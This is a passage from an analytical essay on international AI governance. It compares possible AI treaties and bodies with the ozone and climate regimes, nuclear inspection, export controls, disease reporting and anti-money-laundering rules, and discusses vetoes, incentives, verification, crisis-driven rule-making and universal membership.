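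As with an IAEA for AI, such rewards would hardly tempt the United States or China, and penalties would be weak without them. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans worked because the United States and Western Europe, the largest producers of CFCs, joined at the start and could shut others out. An AI treaty that began without the United States would have few advanced chips or models to withhold. A threshold like Montreal's would not solve this problem. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters, by the UN panel's figures, so a treaty that needed states with two-thirds of that power could never take effect without it. The same rule would protect the United States from having to restrain itself first, but if it also wanted China bound, the treaty would have to name both countries.

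A fund could help with part of the problem by paying poorer states to train regulators, test models and secure their data centres. An auditor can check these extra costs. But the fund could not compensate a leading state for giving up its lead. The ozone fund paid to replace equipment, whereas a government that slows its AI companies may give up military strength and the profits of a whole industry. No one can say in advance how much these are worth.

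Later deadlines for developing countries would be even harder to transfer to AI. Rich countries could let developing countries use CFCs for another ten years because most of those countries used little, and because using CFCs does not make a country more powerful than its rivals. China qualified for the delay as a developing country. Under a limit on frontier AI, even one extra year for China might let it overtake the United States, so the two would probably insist on the same date.

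The most serious difference between CFCs and powerful AI is that powerful AI has no substitute. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which gas did the cooling, so manufacturers could replace CFCs and keep their customers. Governments and companies want powerful AI for its military and economic advantages, and a weaker model does not give them the same advantages. Safety research could narrow this gap if it found ways to make models reliable without much reducing their abilities. Developers would then have to change how they build models, but they would not have to give up the lead that their governments value.

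The choice of what to limit therefore matters a great deal. Developers would lose few customers under a rule that models must not help users make biological weapons, and their own countries would benefit from the rule even if others did not comply. The United States was in a similar position on CFCs in 1987. A cap on how capable models may be is more like a carbon price of $100, because the country that would give up the most by joining would also gain the most by staying out.

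## What the cases share, where they differ, and how far they apply to AI

Most of the difference between the ozone and climate treaties comes from how much their rules cost the states bound by them. Across the eight cases, who could block a decision, who paid, and how breaches were discovered also mattered. The ozone and climate treaties count as one case but have separate rows in the table.

| Case | Who could block a decision | Who paid for compliance | How breaches came to light | Main failure | What limited it |
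|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate science (IPCC) | Any government | Nobody; the panel only reports | Comparing summaries with drafts and chapters | Governments cut findings and stalled the timetable | Delegates could not edit the chapters |
| UN panel and dialogue on AI | No single state | Nobody; the panel only reports | Journalists and academics examined its funding | Ties to donors, and quarrels over who directs the UN's work | Governments cannot edit the reports |
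| Nuclear inspection | Nobody on the IAEA's board; five states in the Security Council | Inspected states, which got help with nuclear power | Inspectors, exiles and intelligence agencies | Powerful states ignored findings or protected offenders | Inspectors' evidence stayed separate from the votes |
| Export controls | Any member | Exporters, in lost sales | Informers and national investigators | Cheating under CoCom, Russian vetoes under Wassenaar | Smaller groups and national laws |
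| AI summits and institutes | Nobody, but any state could decline to sign | Companies that volunteered | Hardly anyone checked | The United States or China often stayed out | States could turn to another forum |
| Disease reporting | The affected state could keep investigators out | The state that reported, in lost trade | Doctors, news reports and other governments | Silence and delay | The WHO could use unofficial sources |
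| Money laundering (FATF) | In practice, no single member | Banks and listed countries | Reviews by other members | Laws that only satisfied reviewers; leniency towards powerful states | Fear of losing foreign banks |
| Ozone treaty | Nobody, if enough members forced a vote | Rich members, through a fund | Measurements of the air | Secret production of CFC-11 | Trade bans, the fund and exposure |
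| Climate treaties | In practice, any member | Mostly each state itself | States' own reports | Free-riding and withdrawal | Cheaper renewable energy |

In every case that stalled, a single state could block the next step. Saudi Arabia could do so in Berlin, Russia in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and any permanent member in the Security Council. Bodies that voted by majority kept working. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach despite Russian and Chinese opposition, and the General Assembly appointed its AI panel despite an American vote against. But a majority cannot make the losing side act. Abolishing vetoes therefore helps most with tasks an organisation can do without the dissenters, such as publishing a report or naming a state that has broken a rule, and much less with limiting what a dissenting state builds.

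Outsiders exposed several of the worst breaches. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret facilities, chemists sampling the air detected the CFC-11, and, by one account, an employee of a trading firm told CoCom about the propeller machines. The states concerned had declared none of this. An AI body that relied only on official reports would probably miss the most serious incidents.

### How one failure leads to another

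A body that cannot reward its members can become a place where they pursue their disputes. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the IAEA had nothing as valuable as sanctions relief to offer in return for access. Its board could still pass critical resolutions, but these made Iran less cooperative. The board had been political long before 2018, so the loss of sanctions relief made an existing problem worse.

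The WHO cannot compensate a state for the trade it loses by reporting an outbreak, so in early 2020 it tried to keep China willing to talk by praising it. The United States later cited political influence as a reason for leaving the WHO. Its departure reduced the organisation's budget, so the WHO now has even less to offer governments that report outbreaks.

Politicisation can also produce a coordination failure. Russia's vetoes at Wassenaar left the other members with national control lists that did not match.

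However, the more power a body has over its members' fortunes, the more they have to fight over. India lobbied to keep Pakistan on the FATF's grey list because the listing hurt Pakistan. The ozone fund has handed out billions of dollars with less trouble, probably because its rules settle in advance who qualifies and tie each payment to an auditable cost. The UN's AI bodies have almost nothing to give or withhold, and so far their members have argued mostly about who should direct the work. If those bodies began distributing computing power to poorer countries, fixed rules like the fund's would matter a great deal.

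### Evidence from larger numbers of organisations

These eight cases can mislead. Six are here because someone has proposed copying them for AI, and people tend to copy organisations that are famous and still active. No prominent proposal is modelled on the Arab Maghreb Union, for example, a North African economic organisation whose members met in full in 2012 for the first time in eighteen years.

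Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, uses the Union as an example in a study of 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. An organisation counted as dead if the standard yearbook listed it as inactive or did not list it at all. Otherwise, it was alive if its members traded with one another at least as much as predicted from the size of their economies, the distances between them and similar factors, and a "zombie" if they traded less but kept meeting. About 52% were alive, 38% zombies and 10% dead.

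Organisations did better when they could attract good staff and let them carry out policy without political interference. CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organisation, put its secretariat in Georgetown to honour Guyana's prime minister, and later struggled to recruit because the city had become poor and violent. An AI body would have a different recruiting problem, since its best candidates could work for AI companies. Well-staffed organisations also coped better with the COVID-19 pandemic, according to later work described in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

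Gray's measure cannot show that an organisation caused its members' trade, and it misses achievements outside trade. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, did little for trade but developed what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping.

Of the 561 international organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ended by 2015, at an average age of 23. Technical and scientific bodies were less likely than others to end, and global organisations lasted longer than regional ones. In *What Kills International Organizations?*, the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that outside shocks are a leading cause of these endings. An organisation can survive losing a dominant member. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that when a region's strongest state leaves, the others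 sometimes respond with reforms. But survival is poor evidence of success, because Gray's zombies survive too. Larger organisations also tend to last longer, but this doesn't show that admitting more members helps, since successful organisations may attract more members.

Hoffman and colleagues (2022) searched 24,096 records to assess whether treaties achieve their aims, and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects quantitatively. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, about 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the results in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on trade and finance had a measurable effect in the intended direction, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security did not. Outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they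 provided for penalties, but procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated among many states tended to achieve less.

The team had planned its comparisons by subject, enforcement and number of members in a published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so it is unlikely to have chosen them because the results were striking. But an average for a whole subject cannot show that a particular treaty failed, and the Montreal Protocol plainly did not. States also choose which treaties to join. A treaty can therefore look effective because its members already intended to do what it requires, or harmful because repressive governments signed it for diplomatic credit. Simmons and Hopkins, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), accept this problem but argue that a treaty can attract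 willing states and still restrain them afterwards.

Trade treaties may work because members can respond to a breach in kind. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so each has a stake in the others' compliance, whereas a government that abuses its own citizens takes nothing from the other parties to a human rights treaty. The result on transparency is discouraging for the AI proposals of November 2026, which are mostly for incident reports and outside checks. Such measures could still be a necessary first step, because a breach has to be noticed before anyone can penalise it.

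Two groups of economists measured how members use money to gain influence. Ten of the fifteen seats on the UN Security Council have two-year terms. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, found that when a country took one of these seats, its aid from the United States rose by 59% and its aid from the UN by 8%. The increase was larger in years of major diplomatic events, and its timing closely followed when the country was elected and when it left. The extra UN aid came mainly from UNICEF, the UN's children's agency.

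Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland published two papers in 2009. *Development Aid and International Politics* covers 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and finds that temporary members of the Council received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. *Global Horse Trading* covers 191 countries from 1951 to 2004 and finds that temporary members were also more likely to take part in IMF programmes. A large shareholder may prefer to do a favour through the World Bank or the IMF because it attracts less attention than direct aid. The findings do not establish that the money changed a vote. They also concern loans and grants, which managers can adjust more discreetly than inspectors can alter a measurement.

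### What is different about AI

Frontier AI depends on a few states and companies, which should make coordination easier than it was for most of the older regimes. The three governments that control chipmaking equipment reached an understanding within months. Concentration also reduces free-riding, because each state keeps a larger share of the benefit of its own restraint. In the earlier example, a state that restrained itself gave up 3.5 to create a benefit of 10, shared among ten states. With only two states, each would get 5 from its own restraint and gain 1.5 overall, even if the other did nothing.

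The military value of AI can reverse this result. Suppose that when only one of the two states restrains itself, the other gains a lead worth 3 and the restrained state loses the same amount. A state that restrains itself alone then gets −1.5, compared with 0 if neither does. If its rival restrains itself, a state gets 8 by carrying on and 6.5 by restraining itself too. The prisoners' dilemma returns whenever the lead is worth more than 1.5. Military value also makes politicisation more likely, because governments have more to protect.

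Private ownership of AI makes both politicisation and incentive problems more likely, since companies hold the evidence and lose money by complying. Public bodies also have far less to spend. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. Britain set up its AI institute with £100 million for two years. However, a company that follows its country's laws is easier to supervise than a secret state programme.

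The ban on biological weapons shows how a country can secretly break a treaty that lacks verification. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret programme with more than 50,000 staff, which the outside world learned about only after a scientist defected in 1989. Laboratories that make vaccines can also make weapons, just as a data centre can train either harmless or dangerous models. Inspectors can at least count chips, but according to a study of a missile treaty that Hatz reviewed, future verification depends on being able to tell permitted AI systems from forbidden ones. Ambiguous evidence also makes it easier for governments to side with their allies.

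Rapid change in AI mostly makes coordination harder, because any standard states agree on will soon be out of date. It might slightly improve incentives, because a government that doubts it will still be ahead in five years has more reason to accept a limit that binds everyone. But this only helps if both leading states are equally unsure.

### Leicht's case against designing institutions in advance

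Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that many advocates of international AI rules mistake a conflict of interests for a coordination problem. They keep looking for a design that would satisfy everyone, but Leicht thinks none exists. The United States could regulate its own companies without a treaty, so it needs little from one. It would not join a Chinese-led scheme, and countries that did would risk losing access to American chips and models. Verifying compliance would expose secrets that both the United States and China guard. Other states have little leverage, and the leading powers may suspect them of wanting rules only to catch up.

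The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about consumer products. As AI became a major political issue, ministers and heads of government took over from the officials who had struck the early compromises, and the law nearly failed. Leicht expects the same to happen repeatedly in any long treaty negotiation, because governments will keep changing their minds about what AI is and why it matters.

Leicht therefore recommends preparing narrow agreements for when interests happen to align. The model is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible when Britain could no longer afford the race to build warships and the United States had little need for more.

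The Kyoto Protocol and Russia's vetoes at Wassenaar fit this argument well. The ozone treaty fits it less well, because its negotiators used trade bans and a fund to change countries' interests rather than waiting for them to align. The treaty also let members tighten its limits as the science and the substitutes improved, so the first limits did not have to be right. Leicht could reply that the United States supported the ozone treaty and would have gained from limits even if no other country had adopted them, whereas no country outside the United States and China has enough power over AI to change those two governments' interests.

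That reply seems right for limits on how capable models may be. It is weaker for shared definitions of incidents or safeguards against biological weapons, where a leading state gives up little. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is close to what Leicht predicted, a narrow arrangement between two leaders with the details missing.

### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, agree that binding rules on frontier AI are close to impossible at present, but think a crisis could change that. A disaster makes inaction more damaging, concentrates authority in a few hands and weakens the governments and companies that would normally block an agreement. They do not want a disaster, but argue that rules usually follow one anyway and are better when somebody has prepared them beforehand.

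Three crises led to different international responses. After the financial crash of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its cyber defences, but little changed internationally because no international body was responsible for dealing with such attacks. COVID-19 killed far more people but did not produce a strong international system.

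They conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, it harms all the major powers about equally, it falls in a field where people trust the experts, and institutions able to respond already exist.

Two of the older regimes support the last condition, because in both cases an existing organisation gained new powers after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to the Additional Protocol, and SARS helped bring about the health regulations of 2005. But only one of the three crises met all four conditions, so the list is closer to a description of 2008 than to a tested rule. The theory can also explain almost any failure, because at least one condition will usually have been missing.

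The atomic bomb is a harder case for them. Few events have shown a new danger more clearly, and for a few years afterwards governments seriously discussed giving an international body control of the technology, as the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan. One of the works Hatz reviewed concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. It also concludes that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. The shock started a debate, but the two sides' interests decided the outcome, much as Leicht would expect.

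An AI disaster would probably start with an identifiable company in the United States or China, and the other country would be tempted to blame it. The two could still cooperate. The crash of 2008 began with American mortgages, but governments worked together because banks were failing on both sides of the Atlantic. The 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and an Australian health website did much less harm. Nobody is known to have died, and the agreements governments reached that autumn were vague or voluntary.

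Preparation is worthwhile even if the theory is only partly right. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements that governments could adopt in sections, as the United States and others did with limits on HFCs years before the 2016 Kigali meeting. They would also give the AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and have companies agree in advance on how to shut down a model. Leicht wants similar drafts ready for late-night negotiations at a summit. But agreements made in a hurry tend to leave people out. Poorer countries had little say in the financial rules written after 2008, although the crash had hurt them too.

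### The case for universal membership

Supporters of universal bodies regard that exclusion as a practical weakness as well as an injustice. Other governments see a rule written by a few as a way for those few to stay ahead, as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan and many developing countries see the export control groups, and they obey it only as far as they must. A small group also cannot cover a technology that spreads so easily, because anyone can run a published model from a country that never joined. On this view, people will accept a finding or a limit as legitimate only if their own government helped make it.

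The FATF's record supports the argument that countries obey grudgingly when they had no part in writing the rules. Many such countries pass the laws the FATF requires but do little about the crime those laws target. The ozone treaty, which every UN member has joined, comes closest to what supporters of this argument want.

The ozone treaty started with the largest consumers of ozone-depleting chemicals and drew in other countries with money and trade measures. Poirier and Hoffman's summary also supports starting with a small group, since treaties from larger forums had smaller effects. They suggest that long consensus negotiations weaken the text. Small groups may also succeed because their members already agree. However, global organisations last longer, which matters for a body that has to report every year for decades.

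Objections to universal bodies are often objections to giving every member a veto. The UN General Assembly is as open to states as the IPCC, but no single government can block its decisions. Wide membership without a veto suits a body that collects evidence, especially as people in every country may bear the risks. It is less useful for limiting frontier models, because a vote of 190 states might embarrass the United States or China but would not give either country a reason to comply.

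The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was an attempt to combine the two approaches. The United States and the Soviet Union settled much of the text between themselves and then opened it to all states. Nearly all joined, but complaints about its unequal terms have continued.
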